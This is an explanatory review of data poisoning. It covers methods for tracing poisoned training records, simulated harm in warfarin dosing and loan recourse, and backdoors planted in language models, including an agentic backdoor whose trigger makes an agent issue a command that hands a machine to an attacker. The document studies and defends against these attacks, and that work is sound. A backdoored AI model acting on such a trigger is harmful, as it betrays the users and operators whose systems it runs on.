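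TRAK can work well on one test and fail on another. Tailor and colleagues tested it on a backdoor in CIFAR-10, where each class had its own small trigger pattern on 50 training images. The 50 images that TRAK ranked highest for a wrong prediction included 0.9% of the responsible ones, no better than random guessing. An approximate influence function found 5.8%. Looking for images with similar features found 98.5%, and their own method, which measures how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without certain records, found all of them. In another test on the same kind of network, they removed the records that each method ranked highest and checked whether correct predictions became wrong. TRAK did almost as well as their own method on that test.

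### Renormalised influence and forensic clustering

Hammoudeh and Lowd identified one reason gradient methods can fail to detect poison. By the end of training, the model fits the poison records well, so their losses and gradients are close to zero. In the example with 50 copies, each gradient is 1/51. An inner product depends on the lengths of both gradients, so records that the model fits badly tend to rank highest, whether or not they have anything to do with the target.

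Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

$$\text{GAS}(z_k,z_t)=\sum_{s}\eta_s\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z_k;\theta_s),\,\nabla\ell(z_t;\theta_s)\big)$$

Here $s$ indexes the saved checkpoints, and every training record counts at each one. In one test, Hammoudeh and Lowd added 150 handwritten digits to 10,000 ordinary photographs and tried to find the training digits that influenced predictions for test digits. Existing methods mostly failed, but renormalising them improved a standard measure of ranking quality by a factor of up to 25.

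To find targets, the method computes an influence score for every training record on each test input that the developer is worried about. An attacker with few records needs each one to have a strong effect, so an attacked input should have an unusual number of very high scores. Ordinary inputs tend to have many weak influences and few strong ones. After finding a target, the method removes the records with exceptionally high scores for that target and leaves the rest of the data alone. When an attack had several targets, finding one was enough to stop the attack on almost all the others.

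Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on images, speech and text, and report that GAS often found every malicious record without flagging a clean one. But networks can learn a rare case from one or two honest examples, and such a case may look much like a target. Removing the records that influence it most could make a correct prediction wrong. An attacker who can add many records, each with a weak effect, might also avoid detection.

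*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a known wrong prediction instead. Its system groups training records by their effect on the model's parameters. It then approximately removes one group's effect from the model, using a method that takes less computation than retraining. If the wrong prediction remains, that group probably didn't cause it, and the system sets the group aside. The system repeats this with smaller groups until only the suspected poison is left. Shan and colleagues tested it against three backdoor attacks and three clean-label attacks on image and malware classifiers. In every case, more than 98.4% of the records it flagged were poison, and it found more than 96.8% of the poison.

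Testing whole groups avoids the error of adding up individual scores. But if the poison is spread over several groups, forgetting any one of them may leave the prediction unchanged, as removing half of the 50 copies does. The method therefore depends on the clustering putting most of the poison in one group.

### Finding planted records in language models

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced parameter gradients with a much smaller set of numbers. Their method, RepT, describes each training example by two quantities taken from one layer of the model. The first is the model's representation of the prompt at its last word or word fragment. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the start of the answer, which indicates how that representation would have to change to produce the answer. RepT then ranks the training examples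 by how similar their descriptions are to that of the unwanted output.

The experiments used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the first two tasks, the models were fine-tuned on about 5,000 instructions, of which 5% were poisoned. The poison was harmful answers in one task and a backdoor in the other, where a trigger word changed the tone of the answer. The third task used 1,000 instructions, of which 100 contained false facts, such as that the symbol for silver is Na. The table gives the average precision, which is 1 if all the poisoned examples rank above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.05 in the first two tasks and 0.10 in the third. LESS is another gradient method, and the TracIn version here includes a normalisation step.

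| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.41–0.66 |
| TracIn | 0.33–0.59 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.34–0.62 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.25–0.51 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

The gradient methods do poorly partly because short answers have larger gradients, so they get high scores whatever they are about. RepT was also faster than LESS, taking 0.43 hours instead of 140 when fine-tuning had changed all parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A single full gradient for this model takes up 25.1 gigabytes, and TracIn ran out of memory.

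The backdoor task was probably too easy to show much about RepT. The poisoned examples were the ones with the trigger word, so a plain text search for that word would have found them too. The similarity search of Tailor and colleagues may likewise have done so well because all the images it had to find carried the same pattern.

The 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues included a harder backdoor. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions. In 500 of them, a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same kind of trigger in a different context and a correct answer. For this backdoor, a similarity search had an average precision of only 0.49, and it selected harmless examples with the trigger twice as often as random selection did. The search found examples containing the trigger but could not separate those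 that taught the wrong answer from the harmless ones.

Similarity search also fails when the false records have nothing in common. When Li and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, the search was hardly better than chance at finding them.

### The question behind a ranking

Attribution methods often give different results because they measure different things. Li and colleagues describe what each method measures by three choices: which model behaviour to explain, what to change about a training record, and how the model then adapts to the change.

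Even when effects are calculated accurately, the ranking of training records depends on which output is measured and how the training is changed. In one logistic regression experiment, ranking records by their effect on the loss for a test image and by their effect on the raw score of its label gave two rankings with an agreement of 0.41. Another comparison ranked records by the effect of one extra training step on a record and by the effect of giving the record more weight and training to the end. Those rankings were almost unrelated, with an agreement of 0.04. Both rankings are valid, but an investigator who wants to know what would have happened without a record needs the ranking for removal and full retraining.

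In the backdoor experiment, TracIn's average precision depended heavily on the choice of behaviour. It was 0.48 with the loss on the model's whole response and 0.87 with the raw score of the wrong answer. The poison had changed only the answer, but the response also included an explanation, so averaging the loss over all the words diluted the answer's contribution.

No single quantity worked best for every method. For the wrongly labelled images, switching from the loss to the raw score of the correct class raised TracIn's average precision from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered an approximate influence function's from 0.54 to 0.42. An investigator who tries only one combination of method and quantity may wrongly conclude that no training records are clearly responsible.

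### Removing the suspects and retraining

Finding planted records does not prove that they caused the prediction. To test this, an investigator can remove the suspected records, train again with the same procedure, and see whether the prediction changes back. As a control, they should also do a separate run that removes the same number of randomly chosen records instead. They should repeat both runs with several random seeds, because retraining alone can change a prediction.

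Li and colleagues tested each method on their backdoor by removing the 500 highest-ranked examples and retraining the model with three seeds. The table gives the averages.

| Examples removed | Share of the poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 80.9% |
| 500 at random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| TRAK, score of the wrong answer | 19.5% | 81.1% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
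| TracIn, lead of the wrong answer over the next best | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, score of the wrong answer | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

The remaining 5% is probably not due to the attack, since the model also gets 5% to 6% of ordinary questions wrong. Removing three quarters of the poison worked as well as removing all of it, but removing a fifth had no effect, so the benefit is not proportional to the share of poison found. A method that finds 20% of the poison therefore does not repair the prediction, even though it finds twice as much as chance would.

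Between these extremes, the result depended heavily on the seed. For the version of TracIn that removed half of the poison on average, attack success varied by 35 percentage points around its mean of 56.3%. LESS, used with the loss on the whole response, removed only 11.3% of the poison, about as much as random selection, but average attack success still fell to 62.0%, with a variation of 29 points. Probably one of the three retrained models failed to learn the backdoor for other reasons, so a single retraining run could have made LESS look successful.

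A prediction that changes back does not prove that the removed records were malicious either. In the other test by Tailor and colleagues, the data contained no poison, but removing the most influential records and retraining made some correct predictions wrong. The prediction for an applicant close to the threshold may depend on only a few honest records. The check can show that certain records caused a decision, but investigators need other evidence to show that someone planted them.

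The removed records may have been poisoned even if the prediction stays the same. The remaining poison may be enough to keep the prediction wrong, as with the 50 copies. The clean model may also have been wrong, which was common among the CIFAR-10 images that were easiest to attack. In that case, removing all the poison would not correct the prediction.

### Tracing insecure code

Code completion models suggest the next lines of a program, and a backdoor can make them suggest insecure code. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system that traces such suggestions to training files. It works without gradients, because companies usually don't keep these when they train large models. CodeTracer starts with an insecure suggestion that a user has reported. A language model summarises what makes the code unsafe, and a search then finds the 500 training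 files with the most similar code. Finally, the language model checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

In most tests, CodeTracer's developers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability. After the developers removed the files it identified, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Tracing one suggestion took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. The clustering method of Shan and colleagues missed 17% to 89% of the poisoned files in the same tests, far more than in its original evaluation. CodeTracer's developers argue that clustering fails because attackers make poisoned code look harmless.

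CodeTracer flags few clean files, but they can make up a large share of the files it flags. In one test, it flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%. Since there were only 20 poisoned files, about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. Some of these may contain the same insecure code by honest mistake. Removing 40 clean files does little harm to a model, but accusing their authors of poisoning could be a serious injustice.

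Searching training records by content works when the poisoned records contain the behaviour they teach the model, but in clean-label attacks they often don't. If poisoned frog pictures have made a model mistake a plane for a frog, a search by content would return thousands of clean frog pictures.

### Seeds and reinforcement learning

Attribution is harder still in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from rewards for its own answers, so the training records are the answers it produced during training. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use a made-up word when it saw another made-up word in the prompt. To do this, Nautiyal gave extra reward, early in training, to some answers that contained the first word. Nautiyal then tested whether attribution methods, including GAS, could find the answers that had received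 the extra reward.

The attribution methods placed many rewarded answers at the top of their rankings, but no method did noticeably better than chance among the steps in which the model was learning. The rewarded answers made up about 9% of all answers and about 40% of those at the top of the rankings. However, Nautiyal also ranked the training steps by the size of their gradients alone, without any information about the habit, and this did as well as or better than the best attribution method with two of the three seeds. The training algorithm learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and the extra reward created such differences. Large gradients therefore showed that the model was learning something, without identifying what it was.

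Part of the problem was that these methods gave every answer in a training step the same score, so Nautiyal also scored answers individually. The training logs did not contain the original text, so this test used new answers generated from a saved model. It measured how often GAS ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it, after correcting for how natural each answer was for the model. Chance would give 50%. The three seeds gave 49%, 62% and 63%. When Nautiyal generated another set of answers from the second model, its 62% fell to 53%, which is indistinguishable from chance. An investigator with a single run could therefore have concluded either that GAS picks out answers with the planted word or that it does no better than chance.

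The rewarded answers helped cause the habit, although the attribution methods could not reliably identify them. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal removed these answers and retrained the model, which made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference with any seed.

The gradients of individual words were more promising. For all three seeds, the gradient of the planted word in the model's answers pointed in a similar direction to the habit. In a long answer, the gradients of the other words obscure this similarity. Nautiyal tested only one planted word, so it is unclear whether the approach would work for a habit that affects whole answers, such as flattery.

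### Manipulated scores and false reports

People who supply training data can also manipulate attribution scores. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) simulated ten organisations that trained an image classifier together without sharing their data. Each organisation's score measured how much its contributions improved the shared model. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the lowest-scoring organisation manipulated its contributions and rose to second place. Its share of the total credit grew from 5.5% to 16.8%, while the model's accuracy changed only from 76.75% to 77.59%.

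In the other eight combinations of data and network, the manipulator rose to between fourth and seventh place. Accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points in one case and rose by 7.1 in another, which suggests that ordinary differences between training runs were large. A standard defence that discards unusual contributions almost never caught the manipulator.

Such scores would be poor evidence about a targeted attack even if nobody manipulated them. They measure contributions to average accuracy, which a targeted attack hardly changes, so an attacker who supplies mostly good data could rank near the top. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead starts from one misclassified input and looks for the participants responsible for it. Jia and colleagues proved that the method can separate honest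 from malicious participants under a formal definition of poisoning, and tested it on five datasets.

When tracing starts from a reported error, someone could also invent an error to throw suspicion on an innocent contributor. The CodeTracer paper acknowledges that its system and earlier forensic methods are vulnerable to this, and suggests that a person review each report before tracing begins.

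## Harm to particular people in simulations and reported incidents

Tracing poisoned data usually starts when someone reports a wrong prediction, but most of the evidence on harm to individuals comes from simulations. The most detailed simulations concern warfarin, a blood thinner that causes bleeding if the dose is too high and fails to prevent clots if it is too low.

### Changes in predicted warfarin doses

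In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski and colleagues trained linear models to predict each patient's weekly dose from demographic details, other medicines and variants of two genes. They used 1,400 patient records, a third of them for training. The attacker knew the training data and the training method, and tried to raise the average error without targeting any particular patient.

The table shows how much the predicted doses changed when 20% of the training records were poison. LASSO is closely related to ridge regression.

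| Position among patients | Dose before the attack (mg per week) | Change in dose, LASSO | Change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 15.5 | 37% | 32% |
| 25th percentile | 21 | 93% | 88% |
| Median | 30 | 139% | 151% |
| 75th percentile | 41.5 | 224% | 274% |
| 90th percentile | 52.5 | 359% | 460% |

With LASSO, predictions changed by at most 37% for a tenth of the patients, by at least 139% for half of them, and by at least 359% for the most affected tenth. Some patients' predictions therefore changed about ten times as much as others', although the attacker did not target particular patients. At 8% poison, which would be about 41 false records among 467 real ones, the median change was still 75%.

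The paper misstates these figures. Its introduction gives 93.49% as the average change for 75% of patients, and a later summary gives 139.31% as the average for half of them. Both numbers are quantiles, so each is the smallest change in its group, and the group's average must be higher. Even if every patient's change were only at the lower end of their band in the table, the average would be about 170% for the most affected three quarters and about 209% for the most affected half.

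Each column ranks the patients separately, so a row doesn't describe a single patient. The patient with the median dose, for example, may not be the one with the median change. The largest percentage changes may belong mainly to patients on low doses, because an increase of 30 mg is 194% of a 15.5 mg dose but only 57% of a 52.5 mg dose.

The percentages also do not show whether the predicted doses rose or fell. A predicted dose can fall by more than 100% only if it becomes negative, which is possible with a linear model. If the poisoned model predicted no negative doses, every change above 100% was an increase, and the attack more than doubled the predicted dose for over half of the patients.

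### What the defence restores

Jagielski and colleagues also tested TRIM, their method of discarding badly fitting training records, on the same data. It brought the mean squared error to within 1% of the clean model's. But they judged the defence only by this average and did not report patients' doses after applying it.

Even when the average error stays this close to the original, one patient's predicted dose could change dangerously. Suppose there are 467 test patients and the clean model has a mean squared error of 144, or a typical error of 12 mg per week. A 1% increase in the mean squared error adds about 672 to the total squared error. If all of that came from one patient whose prediction had been correct, the prediction would move by about 26 mg per week, which would nearly double a dose of 30 mg.

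If the attacker adds one false record for every five real ones, TRIM's mathematical guarantee for plain least squares limits the average error to 1.25 times that of the clean model. This average covers only 80% of the real training records. The guarantee sets no limit on the error for the other 20%, which may be the patient records that TRIM discarded. The guarantee also assumes that TRIM finds the best possible set of records to keep, which it may not.

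### Poison from one average contributor

Attackers rarely control a fifth of the training data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) tested a more realistic 2% poison on data from the same source. Fifty-nine contributors had supplied these data, an average of 1.7% each. The attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a separate sample of similar records.

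Besides the mean absolute error, they counted "acceptable" doses, meaning predictions within 20% of the patient's correct dose. The table shows five of their seven models. A negative number in the last two columns means more patients had an acceptable dose than with the clean model.

| Model | Rise in average error | Fall in acceptable doses | Fall after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 32% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
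| Ridge regression | 29% | 22.3% | 1.1% |
| Neural network | 23% | 11.4% | −2.8% |
| Support vector regression | 15% | 14.1% | 2.9% |
| Huber regression | 1% | −1.1% | −0.8% |
| Median of all seven | 29% | 21.1% | 0.0% |

The 29% rise is a median over models, so it does not describe the median patient. The 21% fall means that for every 100 patients who had an acceptable predicted dose before the attack, about 79 had one afterwards. This is a net figure, so more than 21 may have lost an acceptable dose while others gained one.

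The average error does not show how many patients lost an acceptable dose. The neural network's error rose more than that of support vector regression, but fewer of its patients lost an acceptable dose.

Huber regression, which gives less weight to records that fit badly, was hardly affected, but it is not a dependable defense. In one house-price test by Jagielski and colleagues, its error was more than three times that of an undefended ridge model, because their attack produced false records that resembled real ones.

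TRIM requires the defender to estimate in advance how much poison to remove. If the estimate is too low, poison stays in the data, and if it is too high, TRIM also removes real patients' records. Müller and colleagues therefore run it with several estimates and choose the one at which the training error stops falling sharply. With this change, the number of acceptable doses returned almost to its original level. They report only totals, so it is unknown whether the same patients had acceptable doses before and after.

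The two studies' main figures are not comparable. Jagielski and colleagues measured how far each prediction moved from the clean model's prediction, while Müller and colleagues measured how far predictions were from the right dose. An initially wrong prediction can move a long way and end up closer to the correct value.

### From a predicted dose to a prescription

Nobody prescribed a dose in either study, although Jagielski and colleagues write about the dose "prescribed" after the attack. Doctors who put a patient on warfarin normally measure how long the blood takes to clot and adjust the dose until the result is in the right range. A wrong prediction would therefore mainly affect the first days or weeks of treatment, which can be long enough for a serious bleed.

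Whether a wrong prediction reaches a patient probably depends on its size. An increase of 139% would turn 30 mg per week into about 72 mg, well above the 90th percentile of ordinary doses, and a doctor or pharmacist would have good reason to question it. An increase of 50% would give 45 mg, a normal dose for other patients, so the smaller changes in the table may be more likely to reach a patient. Neither study included clinicians or blood tests, so the share of wrong predictions that would lead to a wrong prescription is unknown.

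In lending, a prediction may take effect without anyone checking it. If a lender's software refuses every applicant who scores below a threshold, and poisoned data pushes an applicant's score below it, the software refuses that applicant immediately.

### More expensive advice for rejected applicants

Poisoning can also harm a rejected applicant without changing the decision. Some lenders' systems can tell the applicant what to change in order to get approved, such as repaying a debt or asking for a smaller loan. Researchers call this recourse, and they usually compute it from a counterfactual explanation, the cheapest change to the applicant's file that would change the model's answer. Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, write it as

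$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y'\big)+C\,\theta(\delta)$$

where $x$ is the applicant's file, $\delta$ the change to it, $h$ the model and $y'$ the wanted answer. The first term penalises changes that fail to produce an approval. The second is the cost of the change, $\theta(\delta)$, multiplied by a constant $C$ that sets how much the cost counts. In the experiments, the cost was the sum of the changes to all the attributes.

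The attack adds records labeled "refused" near the boundary between refusals and approvals, which pushes the boundary away from the applicant. For example, a model might give each applicant the same answer as the most similar past case. If one past applicant with an income of 30,000 was refused and another with 40,000 was approved, the boundary lies at 35,000, and a new applicant with an income of 30,000 needs 5,000 more to reach it. If an attacker adds a refused case at 35,000, the boundary moves to 37,500 and the applicant needs 7,500 more, a 50% increase. Artelt and colleagues proved that a single record placed in this way always increases the change that the chosen applicant needs for approval in a model of this kind.

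In this example, both the clean and the poisoned model refuse the applicant, so a count of flips would miss the harm. Two other people may also be worse off. The clean model would have approved an applicant with an income of 36, but the poisoned model refuses them. It also refuses someone who raised their income to 36 on advice based on the clean model, before the lender retrained it.

Artelt and colleagues tested attacks on everyone, on one group and on one person. They used data on German loan applicants, diabetes patients and US communities, with three kinds of classifier and four methods of finding the advice. The table gives the results for the loan data as ranges over the three classifiers. In the group attack, the attacker poisoned the records of only one sex, and the researchers measured the gap in cost between men and women.

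| Method of finding the advice | Poison, attack on everyone | Rise in cost | Poison, attack on one sex | Rise in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest suitable training record | 10% | 1.06 to 4.94 | 10% | 0.13 to 0.78 |
| DiCE | 10% | 1.93 to 7.59 | 40% | 0.08 to 0.47 |
| FACE | 40% | −0.91 to 2.36 | 40% | 0.22 to 3.18 |
| Prototypes | 20% | 0.38 to 8.33 | 50% | 0.07 to 9.79 |

FACE and the prototype method look for advice that resembles realistic cases, and manipulating them took more poisoned data. With one of the classifiers, the attack on FACE even reduced how much a person would have to change to follow the advice.

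Artelt and colleagues conclude that a relatively small amount of poisoned data is enough. That is fair for the first method, but the attacks on one sex mostly needed 40% or 50%, which is not small. The researchers suggest that men's and women's records overlap too much for an attacker to move the boundary for only one sex.

The size of the harm is also hard to judge. Each cost is a sum of changes in different attributes and has no equivalent in money or effort. The gap between the sexes is an absolute difference, so readers cannot tell from its rise which sex has to do more.

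The attack on one person took the most computing, because each person needs a separate attack and a newly trained model. Artelt and colleagues therefore ran it only for a neural network on the diabetes data, where it also increased how much a person would have to change to get a different prediction. A similar attack on one loan applicant seems plausible, but they did not test it.

A lender might not notice any of these attacks. The classifiers lost accuracy as the amount of poison increased, but less when the attack targeted a group or one person than when it targeted everyone. Two standard methods for detecting unusual records did not reliably find the poison, and often found less of it than random guessing would have.

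### What 250 documents can do

Large language models have far more users than any dosing or lending model, and developers take much of their training text from the open web. In the best-known result on poisoning these models, Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the work in October 2025.

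Souly and colleagues measured the effect by having the models continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger phrase. They calculated the perplexity of the continuations, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 indicated visibly damaged text, and with 250 poisoned documents the rise was over 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

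The study therefore gives little evidence about harm to ordinary users. They would see no effect unless the trigger phrase got into the conversation. Anthropic points out that this could happen without their knowledge if someone put the phrase on a web page that the model later read. But the model would then produce gibberish, which a user would notice at once and could hardly mistake for advice.

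The models had also not gone through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues state that, for this reason, they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the language from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. It remains unclear whether a constant number of documents would be enough for more harmful behaviour or for larger models. The attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them.

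Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a backdoor can survive later training. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and the backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would let an attacker take over the machine.

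With 0.1% poisoned data, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The share of all attempts that produced the command could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, because a request counts toward the 92.7% whether one attempt or all 32 produced it. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, only 10.5% of requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

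This attack comes closer to harming identifiable people, because employees of the named company would trigger it during normal work. Everyone else would be almost unaffected. On a set of ordinary requests, the poisoned models never issued the command. The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so an average score would not have revealed the backdoor.

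Training on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison involves 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the earlier study's 250 documents. The largest model still occasionally issued the command with 0.0005% poison, which is close to the amount in the earlier study, but Hu and colleagues trained only one model at each of the lower percentages.

Other backdoors do not survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), attackers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, so that a phrase in the prompt made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Later training on clean examples of preferred answers removed it. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, with examples from the same public collection, and it hardly changed their backdoor. One possible reason is that the collection, which concerns harmful and harmless answers,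 directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but has little to do with which command an agent should run.

### Campaigns and their known effects

None of these experiments involved a deployed system. Müller and colleagues write that poisoning has already occurred in real life, but one of the two papers they cite for this is the study by Shafahi and colleagues, who attacked their own image classifiers. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) also refers to severe consequences in real-world settings. Its examples include the medical language models with planted misinformation and PoisonGPT, a model that researchers deliberately compromised. Both are demonstrations with no identified victims.

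Some people openly try to poison commercial models. Since January 2026, Poison Fountain has supplied website owners with faulty code for AI companies' crawlers. Its organisers write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", Landymore reports. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, the project is run by five people, some of whom work for large American AI companies, and they were encouraged by the 250-document study.

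That study supports them less than they suppose. It found that 250 documents with the same trigger can teach a model one response to that trigger. Poison Fountain is an indiscriminate attack, meant to make models worse in general by spreading many different errors with no common trigger. The study did not test such an attack, and its models behaved normally when the trigger was absent. Landymore adds that nobody knows how many websites will take part or how easily AI companies can filter out the code.

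AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning has gained 46,000 followers since January 2026, and that coordinated false posts once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. This may not have been data poisoning. AI search summaries usually draw on web pages that the system finds at the time of the search, so a false post can appear in one without having been in the training data. In that case, removing the post would correct the summary without retraining the model.

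Other coverage is mostly about what might happen. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement, but presents damage to future models only as a possibility. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), an introduction for businesses, claims that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, but leaves out the trigger.

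None of these reports names a person who received a wrong diagnosis, dose or loan decision because of poisoned training data. This is only weak evidence that there are no such people, because victims of targeted attacks and developers usually have little reason to suspect poisoning.

### What an affected person can demand under EU law

In the European Union, a person who suspects that data poisoning affected a prediction about them has some rights, but not the right to have the training data checked for poisoning.

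Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human review, give their own view and contest the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A warfarin dose that a doctor has actually considered would normally fall outside this article.

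Article 15 of the GDPR also gives people access to their own data and to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the lender could explain the poisoned model's logic accurately without mentioning the attack. Article 16 lets people have errors in their own data corrected, but this does not help when the false records are not about them. An applicant would benefit more from learning which few training labels the decision depends on, but the GDPR does not expressly require a lender to work this out.

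Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring, to take suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. A credit applicant who thinks a provider has neglected this duty can complain to the supervising authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the decision. This right covers credit scoring but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device, so a patient given a wrong warfarin dose could probably not rely on it.

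Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. For credit scoring, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. The date for Article 15 may therefore have changed.

Compensation is harder to get than an explanation. Article 82 of the GDPR covers damage caused by a breach of that regulation, but a successful attack does not by itself prove that the lender broke the law. The applicant would also have to show that the breach caused the refusal, which would require the training data and a model trained without the suspect records. Only the lender can provide these.
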